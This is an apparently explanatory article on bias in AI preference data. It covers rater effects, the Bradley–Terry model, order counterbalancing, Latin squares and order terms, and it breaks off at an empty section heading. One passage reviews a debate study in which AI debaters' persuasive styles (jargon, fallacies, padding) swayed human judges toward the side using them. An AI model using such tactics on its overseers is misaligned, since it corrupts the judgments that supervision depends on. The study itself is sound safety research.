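# Biases in AI preference data: what study design can remove and what must be modeled or accepted

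## How is preference data collected, and what counts as a bias in it?

To collect preference data, developers have people read a prompt and two responses written by AI models, then mark the better one. Developers use tens of thousands of these judgments to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They rely on human judgments because no formula or automatic check captures much of what people want from an answer, such as an engaging story or a suitable tone, but people can usually tell which of two attempts is better. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

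The rater is the person or AI model that makes the judgment, and the preference label is the rater's recorded choice. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the exact mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown.

### From a prompt to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey of the method, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to many different models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and the user should check recent sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. It was correct, but it was also longer, more cautious and more polite, and the label doesn't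 show which of these qualities mattered. The label also doesn't guarantee that the chosen response is right. Lambert points out that it is often just better than the alternative.

Few developers describe this step in detail, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) does so for a dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The team started with real user prompts, generated two responses to each with different models from a pool of 17, and sent every pair to three to five raters. The raters chose from six options, ranging from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better" with no tie, plus a seventh for rejecting both responses. Raters also justified their choice in a sentence or two. The team discarded any pair that even one rater had rejected. For each remaining pair, they kept the three labels that agreed most with each other and averaged them, or dropped the pair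 if those three were still far apart. More than 6,400 raters contributed, and the final dataset has 40,476 comparisons.

Next comes the reward model, a language model that developers have refitted to output a single number, a score for a given response to a given prompt. The standard link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

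$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the Ramaphosa answer has a score of 1.5 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The formula turns the gap of 1.1 into a probability of 0.75, so about three raters in four should pick the Ramaphosa answer. The score gap is the log-odds of the preference. Here the odds are 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1. Scores of 11.5 and 10.4 would give the same prediction, since only the gap matters.

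Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. In this example, a label for the Ramaphosa answer carries a penalty of −log 0.75, or 0.29, and a label for the Zuma answer carries a penalty of 1.39, so a surprising label moves the scores more. The standard formula has no separate term for a rater's habits or the screen layout, so if raters favor polite answers, for whatever reason, those answers get higher scores.

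In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Wang and colleagues did this to a version of Meta's Llama, using a reward model trained on the English part of their data. The Llama model's score on Arena Hard, a set of 500 challenging user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov and colleagues introduced a method that uses the same labels and formula without a separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly to make chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. A slant in the labels can therefore reach the finished model through either method.

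### Labeling as a kind of survey

A rater sees much the same things as a web survey respondent: some text, a question and a fixed set of answers. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, argue that the similarity goes beyond what raters see, and that decades of research on how people answer survey questions should apply to labels. In the account they adopt, answering well takes four steps, though people can skip steps or go back.

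The first is comprehension, in which the rater works out what the question means. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. The second stage is retrieval, in which the rater searches memory for relevant facts, such as who governs South Africa. (Wang and colleagues encouraged their raters to search the internet as well, but banned them from using language models.) The third stage is integration, in which the rater combines what they know into a judgment, perhaps weighing a correct name against a stiff tone.

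In the final step, the rater maps that judgment onto one of the options on the screen. This step may have affected the labels in the NVIDIA data. Labels from the vendor that handled general, science and coding prompts cluster around "better" in both directions, while those from the vendor that handled multilingual prompts cluster around no difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would leave less to choose between the responses. Vendor and prompts changed together, so these data can't be used to separate the two explanations, a problem called confounding.

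All four steps take effort, and people commonly satisfice, meaning they take shortcuts to an answer that seems good enough. Eye-tracking studies show that survey respondents don't read every option in a long list. Respondents also tend to skip instructions, particularly when they think they already know the concept, and some repeatedly pick the option in the same position. A rater who satisfices might read the first response closely and skim the second, or assume that a well-formatted answer is correct.

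Eckman and colleagues point out limits to the analogy between survey respondents and raters. Respondents answer many different questions and then finish, whereas raters make the same kind of judgment repeatedly and often decide when to stop. Respondents also mostly answer questions about themselves, while raters mostly judge something else, although "which response is better?" is closer to an opinion question than "is there a bicycle in this photo?".

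Surveys and labeling projects differ most in purpose. A survey estimates something about a population, such as the share of adults without health insurance. A labeling project produces examples from which a model learns to predict labels it hasn't seen. Any one label therefore matters little, but a reward model can learn a slant that recurs across thousands of them. Labeling projects also use few raters per item. In their course slides *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) put the usual number at about three labels per item, far too few to represent a population on any single comparison.

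### Bias relative to a target

A bias in preference data is a systematic difference between the labels and the target judgment, which is the judgment the developers want the labels to capture. Nobody can identify a bias without first stating that target, because "Which response is better?" has no correct answer until the developers decide what they mean by "better". A survey question about whether someone has health insurance is different because it has a factual answer, whatever the survey is for.

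Suppose two responses are equally accurate, but one is twice as long and 65% of raters prefer it. If the target is accuracy, the labels should split evenly, so the extra 15 points are an error, and the reward model will learn a score gap of about 0.62 where there should be none. If the target is user satisfaction and users do enjoy the longer answer, the 65% is a legitimate preference, and "correcting" it would damage the data. But raters are usually not the users, so their preference for length is legitimate only to the extent that users share it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had to guess what the people who wrote the prompts intended.

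Ouyang and colleagues told the InstructGPT raters to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, even if a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". A label that favors a cooperative answer to a dangerous request is therefore correct under the training instructions but wrong under the evaluation instructions.

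Wang and colleagues found a milder mismatch in code. They had asked raters to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an accepted style, as well as whether it worked. A reward model trained only on those coding labels picked the right program in 54.8% of the coding problems in JudgeBench, a test where only correctness counts. One trained only on the science labels did so in 66.7%. They hypothesize that the coding labels measured something broader than the test did. If so, the labels are a biased measure of correctness but a reasonable measure of what a working programmer wants.

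The target can also differ between raters. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat a label as a true value plus error, where the true value is either shared by all raters or specific to each one. They tried both versions on a dataset in which four raters decided whether one sentence followed from another. Two months later, the same raters reviewed the pooled labels and explanations without knowing who had written them.

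The definition of an error affected whether errors appeared to come from difficult sentences or inconsistent raters. In the first analysis, an error was any departure from the consensus, and most of the variation in error came from the sentences (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale, against 0.30 for the raters). In the second, an error was a label that the same rater later rejected, and nearly all the variation came from the raters (1.19, against 0.05 for the sentences). Four raters are too few to estimate the rater figures precisely, but the reversal is large.

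### Error that averages out and error that doesn't

Raters disagree even when the target is fixed. Those who labeled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Some disagreement is random error, which occurs when a rater is distracted or tired, or clicks the wrong button. These mistakes go in both directions, while systematic error pushes ratings in one direction.

Collecting more labels reduces random error but not bias. Suppose 60% of raters would prefer response A under ideal conditions, but something about the task raises that share to 68%. With 25 raters, the typical random error in the measured share is about 9 points, enough to hide the 8-point bias. With 2,500 raters, the random error falls below 1 point, but the measured share is still about 68% instead of 60%.

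The two can overlap, because carelessness that is random in each rater can still shift the total. Suppose 80% of attentive raters prefer A, but a fifth of all raters choose by coin flip. The overall share preferring A falls to 74%, and adding more raters does not correct it. A still wins, but the score gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. This shrinking of a real difference toward zero is called attenuation.

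Ghafouri and colleagues found evidence that some answers carry little information. In PRISM, one rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Inconsistent raters can also shift the overall results. In a second dataset, where 100 raters scored how harmful various prompts were, the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the other half. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts.

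Part of that gap may arise because a rater who answers erratically has little room to err upward on a prompt that deserves 95. The consistent raters may also be stricter, in which case filtering changes whose judgment the data represent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model. The raters scored single items, so the figures don't transfer directly to choices between two responses. Still, they are a good reason not to assume that the errors of inconsistent raters cancel out.

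### Four sources of bias

In their slides, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter sort the problems of labeled data by whether the labels are correct, who does the labeling and which items get labeled. For preference labels, it helps to divide the influences on a rater's choice a little differently, into four sources.

| Source | What it includes | In the South African example |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | The order of the responses, labels that show where they came from | Whether the Ramaphosa answer comes first, or carries the name GPT-4 |
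| Raters | Knowledge, values, strictness, care | Whether the rater follows South African politics |
| Instrument | Wording of the question, answer options, instructions, layout | Whether the question is "which is better?" or "which is more accurate?" |
| Content | Length, confidence, formatting, agreement with the user | The extra sentence that advises checking recent sources |

A study can change anything in the first three rows without changing either response. It can swap the order, use a different rater or reword the question, and random assignment can then keep many of these influences from correlating with particular responses. It can't change content this way, because content is part of what the rater is judging. Cutting the advice from the Ramaphosa answer to match the other answer's length, for example, creates a new response, which raters may judge differently.

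## What does randomization remove, and what does it leave behind?

Suppose a labeling project always shows GPT-4's answers first. If raters tend to prefer whichever answer they read first, the labels will overstate GPT-4's quality, and nobody can tell from the labels how much of its lead comes from being shown first. Choosing the order of each pair by coin flip fixes this. GPT-4's answers then come first about half the time, regardless of their length, politeness or accuracy, so being shown first no longer favors one model or style over another.

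Randomizing the order of the responses doesn't stop raters from favoring the first one they read, so that habit still decides some of the labels. Eckman and colleagues make the same point about the order of items in a labeling session. Shuffling the items doesn't eliminate order effects, but it keeps any one order from affecting all raters in the same way.

### Three conditions for removing a bias

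Randomization can remove a bias only if researchers can vary its source without changing the responses. Of the four sources of bias, only content can't be varied this way. Researchers can still randomize whether an answer is short or long, but they are then comparing different texts.

The assignment must also be independent of what the responses contain. If an interface lists responses in the order they finish generating, their positions will vary from pair to pair and might look random, but shorter responses will usually come first, which confounds position with length.

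Putting a model's answers first half the time doesn't guarantee this independence. Suppose model A is compared equally often with models B and C, and its answers always come first against B and second against C. A comes first half the time overall, but if raters favor the first answer, they will overrate A against B and underrate it against C. *OSCAR*, a statistical analysis of AI raters (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shows that the balance has to hold within each rater and each comparison.

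Finally, randomizing a factor is appropriate only if the developers want the average over its settings. They usually do for the order of the responses, since neither order is the correct one, but usually not for the wording of the question. If half the raters are asked to choose the "more helpful" response and the other half the "more accurate" one, the average mixes the two criteria and measures neither one on its own. Randomizing a source label has a similar problem. If half the raters see the name GPT-4, the average includes half of the name's influence, when the developers probably wanted none.

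### An early case from web search

Search engine researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. People click on high-ranked results partly because they are high on the page. In one laboratory study, researchers sometimes swapped Google's top two results. When the swap put the more relevant result second, participants clicked on the top result in 12 of 36 cases and on the more relevant one in only 9.

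Radlinski and Joachims (2006) proposed a remedy called FairPairs in *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs*. The search engine divides its ranking into neighboring pairs, starting from either the first or the second result by coin flip, and swaps each pair with 50% probability. No result moves more than one place, so the ranking stays nearly as useful to users. When a user clicks the lower result in a pair, the engine records a vote for it over the result just above. Each document can receive a vote only when it is in the lower position, so both are at the same disadvantage.

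The proof that this works requires two assumptions. Clicks must depend on how relevant the documents are and not on which documents they are, and a document's own relevance must affect its clicks more than the relevance of the document above it does. Under those assumptions, the document with the higher click rate when shown in the lower slot is always the more relevant one.

Radlinski and Joachims tested the method for about three months on a search engine for some 350,000 academic articles, with users who didn't know about the experiment. They recorded 48,976 clicks from 44,399 queries. To create pairs in which one result was probably more relevant, they had the engine insert the fiftieth result near the top of the list. The fiftieth result drew significantly fewer clicks in the lower slot of a pair than a result from the original top five did. Users were also slightly less likely to click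 on the lower result when the fiftieth result was above it, perhaps because a bad result made them give up. This effect was much smaller than the effect of a document's own relevance, so the second assumption held.

The proof shows only that click rates identify the better document, not that the difference in click rates measures how much better it is. This limit matters more for preference data, because a reward model learns how much better one response is as well as which one is better.

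### Why balanced order shrinks differences

Suppose that raters with no position bias would prefer response X to response Y with log-odds of 1.0, or 73.1% of the time, and that coming first adds 0.5 to a response's log-odds. If X always comes first, the log-odds in the labels will be 1.5, which is 0.5 too high.

Now suppose the study counterbalances the order, so each response comes first equally often. X wins 81.8% of the time when it comes first and 62.2% when it comes second. The average is 72.0%, or log-odds of 0.94. Counterbalancing has reduced the error from 0.5 to 0.06, but the remaining error grows quickly with the position effect.

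| Position effect (log-odds) | X wins when first | X wins when second | Average | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 72.0% | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 2.0 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 0.45 |

X stays ahead in every row, but its lead shrinks, as it does with careless raters. Here the lead shrinks because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as it approaches 100%. In the second row, appearing first raises X's share by 8.7 points and appearing second lowers it by 10.9, so the two effects don't cancel.

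Liu, Liu and colleagues give a rule for the size of the loss. Let *D* be the share of raters who pick the first of two equally good responses, minus the share who pick the second. When the order is balanced and the responses are closely matched, the measured log-odds are about 1 − *D*² times the true log-odds. If raters pick the first of two equally good responses 90% of the time, *D* is 0.8 and the measured log-odds are about 36% of the true value. Small position effects do little damage, because halving *D* cuts the loss to about a quarter.

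In a test of the rule on AI raters, position effects estimated on one set of questions were used to predict how much each rater's apparent sensitivity to quality would shrink on another set. Across 15 raters, the predicted and observed shrinkage had a correlation of 0.99 on a log scale. When each rater's answers were averaged over both orders, a common way to deal with position bias, the median rater kept 93% of the sensitivity it had when the statistical model accounted for position, but Llama-4-Scout kept only 54%. A developer who screens out insensitive raters could therefore discard one whose main problem is position bias. In one of the datasets, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 raters for sensitivity before the correction for position and 15th after it.

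Medical statisticians call this shrinkage non-collapsibility. *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021) illustrates it with a trial in which the treatment multiplies the odds of death by nine in each of two groups of patients. Pooling the groups lowers the odds ratio to 5.4, even though each group has equal numbers of treated and untreated patients. The difference in death rates, by contrast, is 40 percentage points both in each group and overall. The shrinkage comes from measuring the effect as an odds ratio, not from a flaw in the randomization.

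The 72.0% figure is therefore exactly right if the target judgment is the average over the two orders, but 1.1 points too low if the target is what raters would choose without a position habit.

### When some pairs shrink more than others

If every gap shrank by the same proportion, the shrinkage would hardly matter for training. In the formula in Liu and colleagues' survey of RLHF, the ideal result of reinforcement learning depends only on the reward divided by the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If all the rewards were halved, a developer could halve the penalty and get the same model.

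But the shrinkage isn't proportional, even when the position effect is constant. With a position effect of 2.0, a true gap of 1.0 becomes 0.45, while a gap of 2.0 becomes 1.05, more than twice as much. Suppose A beats B by 1.0 and B beats C by 1.0. The balanced data put both gaps at 0.45, which implies that A should beat C by 0.90, yet the direct comparison gives 1.05. No set of scores fits all three results. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for combining AI and human judgments, shows that data averaged over both orders usually don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, even when the raters do within each order.

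A position effect that varies with content is more dangerous. Suppose two answers to the same question, P and Q, are each compared with a third, R. P is better than R by 1.0, and Q is better by 0.6. P is long and technical, so comparing it with R is tiring, and raters rely on position, with an effect of 2.0. Q is short, and the position effect is only 0.5. With balanced order, P's measured lead over R is 0.45 and Q's is 0.57. Both comparisons have the right winner, but a reward model trained on them would rank Q above P.

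Although the study assigned order independently of content, a distortion related to content remains. Pairs that are hard to compare look closer to ties than they are. If long or technical responses are harder to compare, a reward model will give too little weight to differences in quality among them.

Even with randomized order, the average result can favor the worse response if coming first helps one response in a pair more than the other. Suppose X is better by 0.3, but Y gains 2.0 from coming first and X gains nothing. X wins 57.4% of the time when it comes first and 15.4% when it comes second. The average is 36.4%, so Y looks better. Radlinski and Joachims ruled this out by assuming that only a document's relevance and position matter.

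### Random order, both orders and Latin squares

The simplest design randomizes the order of the two responses separately for each label. This takes no extra work, but it balances the order only over many labels. If three raters label a pair, there is a one-in-four chance that all three see the same order. Across a large dataset, these imbalances don't favor any particular kind of response, so they add random error rather than bias.

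Showing every pair in both orders equally often removes this extra error. The benefit grows with the size of the position effect. In the example of X and Y, exact balance lowers the variance of X's measured share by about 5% if the position effect is 0.5 and by about half if it is 2.0. In the second case, random order would require nearly twice as many labels for the same precision.

Showing each pair in both orders takes at least two labels per pair, so a budget of 10,000 labels covers at most 5,000 pairs. A reward model has to judge responses it has never seen, and the lost variety may hurt it more than the extra precision helps. With an AI rater, getting the second label only means running the model again. Human raters may remember their first answer, so the two orders should go to different people.

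Two responses have two possible orders, but the number grows fast when raters rank several responses or work through a series of items. Four items have 24 orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. A Latin square is a small set of orders in which each item takes each position exactly once. *Argus* (2020), a paper on a tool for planning experiments, gives an example with four conditions, where using every order requires participants in multiples of 24 and a Latin square requires only multiples of four.

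For three items, the orders ABC, CAB and BCA form a Latin square. The University of Waterloo's *Balanced Latin Square Generator* uses this example to show a weakness. A comes directly before B in two of the three orders, and B never comes directly before A. If a terrible response makes the next one look better, which is a carry-over effect, B will benefit in those two orders whenever A is terrible. A balanced Latin square removes the bias from immediate carry-over by having each item directly follow every other item equally often. With three items this takes all six possible orders, so the design only reduces the number of orders needed when there are four or more items.

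Researchers have used such squares with both human and AI participants. *edibble* (2023), a paper on software for designing experiments, describes a study in which raters assessed Japanese compositions in orders drawn from three balanced squares of size ten. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) presented language models with ten therapeutic frameworks in ten orders.

Researchers can also use a Latin square to assign which version of an item each person sees. *EMTeC* (2024), an eye-tracking study of machine-generated text, had 42 items in 14 versions each, produced by different combinations of model and settings. It spread them over 14 lists, so each participant read every item once and saw each version equally often. A preference study could combine two orders with two source labels to make four versions of each comparison. Each of four groups of raters could then see a quarter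 of the comparisons in each version, with the quarters rotated between groups, so that nobody would judge the same pair twice.

| Design | Bias from order | Variance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Balanced on average, uneven in small samples | Highest, because chance decides how often each order occurs | One label per pair is enough |
| Both orders for every pair | Exactly balanced within each pair | Lower, by 5% to about half in the example | At least two labels per pair |
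| Latin square | Each item takes each position equally often; a balanced square also evens out immediate carry-over | Usually lower than with random order | Advance planning, and raters in fixed multiples |

All three designs leave the attenuation in place, because they control how often each order occurs and not how strongly raters react to it.

### Adding an order term to the Bradley–Terry model

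A study can avoid the attenuation by estimating the position effect instead of averaging over it. Davidson and Beaver extended the Bradley–Terry model for this purpose in 1977. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain that the same formula covers taste tests, where the first sample may have an advantage, and sports, where the home team does. If response A comes first, then

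$$\text{log-odds(A preferred to B)} = r_A - r_B + \beta$$

where $\beta$ is the advantage of first position. If A comes second, the sign of $\beta$ changes.

In the first example, X's log-odds are 1.5 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The midpoint, 1.0, is the true gap, and half the difference, 0.5, is the position effect. This method gives the right answer because it converts each share to log-odds before averaging. In practice, each pair has too few labels for this calculation, since a response that wins all three of its comparisons has infinite log-odds. Analysts therefore estimate $\beta$ from all the pairs together. Standard software can do this, including the package that *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025) describes. A developer can then leave $\beta$ out when the reward model scores new responses.

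The position effect cannot be estimated without a record of which response was shown first. Preference datasets often lack this record because they store each pair only as a preferred and a less preferred response, which is all the standard training formula uses.

The order must also vary in a way that the scores can't explain. Suppose a developer compares a new model with several old ones and always puts the new model first. A high score for the new model and a large position effect then predict the same labels, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. Showing even one of those pairs in both orders would separate them, but Cai and colleagues prove that this isn't always necessary. If the developer also compares two of the old models with each other, the score gaps among these two and the new model have to add up, and any surplus reveals the position effect. This estimate depends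 heavily on the Bradley–Terry formula being right, so a random order is safer.

Small datasets cause a different problem. Butler and Whelan give an example with four teams and five games in which the best-fitting home advantage is infinite, because the model can then predict every result with certainty. A few labels that all happen to favor the first response would likewise make the estimated position bias infinite.

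Raters may also need separate order terms. Suppose half the raters favor the first response by 2.0 and the other half favor the second by 2.0. X then wins 61.1% of the time in either order. A single order term would be estimated at zero, and the estimated gap between the responses would be 0.45 instead of the true 1.0. Position effects do vary among AI raters. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that swapping the responses left the chosen position unchanged in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated separate effects of −0.11, −0.57 and −2.35 for three AI raters, where a negative number favors the second response. Separate terms are practical for an AI rater that judges thousands of pairs, but harder to estimate for a person who labels fifty.

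The basic model also assumes that position matters equally for every pair. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, relaxes this for chess, where White moves first. His model lets White's advantage grow with the average strength of the two players, on the theory that stronger players exploit it better. In 11,802 decisive tournament games, he found only a hint of such growth. Butler and Whelan describe a model in which every team has its own home advantage. They note that a single shared advantage often fits, though sometimes only because there is too little data to detect differences between teams. In the example of P, Q and R, a shared order term would fall between 0.5 and 2.0, so part of the distortion would remain.

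Even with those limits, an order term can help. In four datasets of AI judgments, Liu, Liu and colleagues found that adding a separate order term for each rater cut the error in predicting new labels by 14% to 23%. In one dataset, it also changed the top-ranked model from claude-v1 to GPT-4, in agreement with a ranking based on human votes.

The same approach doesn't work for length or tone. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the position effect can be estimated because the same two responses can appear in either order. A response's length is fixed, so the effect of length on raters can't be separated from the response's own score.

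### Withholding, standardizing and sampling

Randomization is one of four tools that a study can use against an unwanted influence.

| Tool | What the study does | Example | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomizing | Varies the factor independently of the responses | Flips the order of each pair at random | Attenuation, and any effect that varies with content |
| Withholding | Keeps the factor out of the raters' sight | Removes the names of the models | Clues in the responses themselves |
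| Standardizing | Gives every rater the same setting | Uses one tested wording of the question | The effect of that setting, in every label |
| Sampling | Chooses which raters and prompts enter the study | Recruits raters who resemble the users | Differences the sample doesn't cover |

Withholding information works better than randomizing it when raters can do without it. If raters don't see a model's name, the name doesn't affect their choices, so there is no effect to average out and no attenuation. A study can't withhold order, because raters have to read one response before the other. Withholding can also slow raters down. Eckman and colleagues report that raters work faster when they see a suggested label, but may trust it too much and leave its errors uncorrected.

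Standardizing suits factors that developers want at one particular setting, such as the wording of the question. Many survey teams spend weeks or months drafting and testing questions until most people understand them the same way, then try them on a small group. Using a single wording keeps accidental differences between versions out of the data. But if that wording slants the answers, it slants all of them, and developers have no second version to compare it with.

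Sampling determines whose judgments the average represents. If a project randomly assigns pairs of responses among 50 programmers, no model's responses will go disproportionately to the strictest ones. But the labels will still reflect only programmers' preferences unless the project recruits other people.

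## How large are order effects, and does counterbalancing cancel them?

Raters who labeled a preference dataset for NVIDIA preferred the second response on 41.6% of tasks and the first on 36.5%. Their averaged labels on the rest were ties. Chance is unlikely to explain the 5.1-point gap, because with about 9,100 tasks it would typically move the gap by only 0.9 points. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) offered two explanations but couldn't tell which was right. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or raters may have favored the response they read last, a recency effect.

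Randomizing the order would have settled the question, because strong and weak models would have been shown second about equally often. Recording which model wrote each response would also have helped, because analysts could have compared each model's win rates when shown first and when shown second.

Before choosing, the same raters scored each response separately for helpfulness. The second response scored higher on 39.3% of tasks and the first on 33.9%, a gap about as large as the one in their choices. The lean toward the second response therefore existed before raters chose, which fits the idea that stronger models filled the second slot. But raters could see both responses while scoring, so a recency effect could also have raised the second score. The scores would be better evidence if different people had rated each response without seeing the other.

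Most of the gap comes from mild preferences. Raters called the second response "slightly better" on 18.5% of tasks and the first on 14.8%. This pattern is consistent with position influencing raters when the responses are close in quality, though small differences in quality could also produce it. Among these mild preferences, raters favored the second response 56% to 44%, so *D* is about 0.11 if position explains all of this difference. By the rule for attenuation, balanced order would then shrink the measured gaps by only about 1%.

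Wang and colleagues also trained an AI rater on this dataset, and for some versions they added a copy of each pair with the responses and label swapped. Swapping teaches the AI rater not to favor either position, but it doesn't correct the labels. A response that won only because it came second is still marked as the winner after the swap.

### Speaking first in a debate

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap in debates between AI models. Some researchers hope to supervise advanced AI by having two models argue for different answers while a person picks the winner. The study tested this with debates about four detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The sides alternated, each giving an opening, an argument and a rebuttal. The analysis covered 369 people.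 Each judged one debate without having read the story, and earned a bonus for picking the side that accused the real culprit.

In the four debates without manipulation, 75% of participants were right when the true side spoke first (32 people) and 32% were right when it spoke second (40 people). Across all the debates, including those with manipulated arguments, the figures were 63% and 41%.

Speaking order was fixed within each story, however. The true side always spoke first in *Our Quarterback Is Missing* and *The Diamond Necklace*, and always second in *The Missing Briefcase* and *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy*. The 75% and 32% figures therefore come from different pairs of stories, and differences between the stories could explain part of the gap. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues argue that this balance lets them estimate the effect of order without confounding, but it only ensures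 that the first speaker isn't always right.

On the log-odds scale, the problem is that there are two results and three unknowns. Let $s_1$ be the average strength of the true side's case in the stories where it spoke first, $s_2$ its strength in the other two, and $\beta$ the advantage of speaking first. Then

$$s_1 + \beta = 1.10 \qquad s_2 - \beta = -0.75$$

If the two pairs of stories were equally difficult, $\beta$ would be about 0.93, and participants would have been right about 54% of the time without an order effect. If order had no effect, the difference in difficulty would have to be 1.85. The verdicts alone are consistent with either explanation, or with any mix of the two.

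Other information about the stories can narrow this down. An accuracy figure for each story can be calculated from the verdicts of participants who explained them in writing. Readers of the website the stories come from also vote on which suspects are guilty, and six AI models judged the debates.

| Story | True side spoke | Participants correct | Culprit's share of readers' guilty votes for the two suspects | AI models correct, no manipulation |
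|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | First | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | First | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Second | 29% | 58% | 3 of 6 |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Second | 51% | 86% | 5 of 6 |

Accuracy clearly depends on the story, since it differed by 22 points between the last two stories even though the true side spoke second in both. But the website's readers didn't find those two stories harder than the first two. Each pair has one easy and one difficult case, and the culprit's average share of the votes was 68% in the first pair and 72% in the second. This favors a real order effect over a difference in difficulty between the pairs.

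This evidence isn't conclusive, because the readers had the full stories and the participants had only the debates. In *The Diamond Necklace*, the debate mentioned marks that the culprit's heels could have left in the carpet. Participants who relied on physical evidence in that story were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. Hardly anyone cited physical evidence in the two stories where the true side spoke second, so those debates may have given participants less to go on. The AI models did better on those two stories, but they chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts, so they may also have had a position bias.

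The reported significance level (p < .001) treats the participants as independent evidence about order. They are good evidence about these four debates, but a comparison between stories has a sample of only four, however many participants there are. Reversing the speaking order for half of the participants in each story would have fixed this. It would have required little rewriting, because each speech followed a fixed plan instead of responding to the opponent's exact words.

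The study's main result doesn't have this problem. The researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in one of four persuasive styles: returning repeatedly to an early fact, using jargon, using logical fallacies, or adding another supporting reason to lengthen the case. In every story, they gave each style sometimes to the true side and sometimes to the false one, so the strengths of the story and the advantage of speaking first couldn't favor the manipulated side overall. On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

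The estimated effects of individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but the study was too small to establish an effect for any one style. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it swayed at least one of the six AI models and pushed none the other way. The 8.6-point estimate therefore applies to styles selected for their effect, and ordinary variation in style may matter less.

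Counterbalancing wouldn't remove the influence of persuasive style, because an argument keeps its style whether it comes first or second. Style and order may also interact. The first speaker won 71% of verdicts when neither side used a persuasive style, 67% when the first speaker used one, and 50% when the second speaker did. Only the second speaker visibly gained from using one, but the 71% comes from just 72 people and could easily be off by ten points.

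### When the first option is always correct

One result from multiple-choice questions also doesn't separate the effect of an option's position from that of its content. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 420 people questions from several tests, including GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions. Participants chose Option 1 on 38.2% of the GPQA questions, compared with 20.9% on other multiple-choice tests. The researchers treated this as evidence of a bias toward the first option.

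But Option 1 was the correct answer to every GPQA question, because the source file listed the correct answer first and nobody shuffled the options. The 38.2% is therefore also the participants' accuracy. Suppose a share *k* of answers came from people who knew or looked up the answer, and the rest were guesses that landed on Option 1 with probability *g*. Then

$$0.382 = k + (1-k)\,g$$

If guesses are spread evenly, *g* is 0.25 and *k* is about 18%. If nobody knows anything, *g* is 0.382. A modest amount of knowledge explains the result just as well as a preference for the first option.

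The comparison with other tests doesn't help much either, because they had between two and eleven options, so the chance of guessing Option 1 at random ranged from 9% to 50%. To isolate the bias, the researchers would need to shuffle the options for each participant, then count how often people chose Option 1 when it was wrong. They randomized the order of the questions, but not the options within each question. The AI model's GPQA score of 68.2% is ambiguous for the same reason, since favoring the first option would have raised it.

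### Position bias in AI raters

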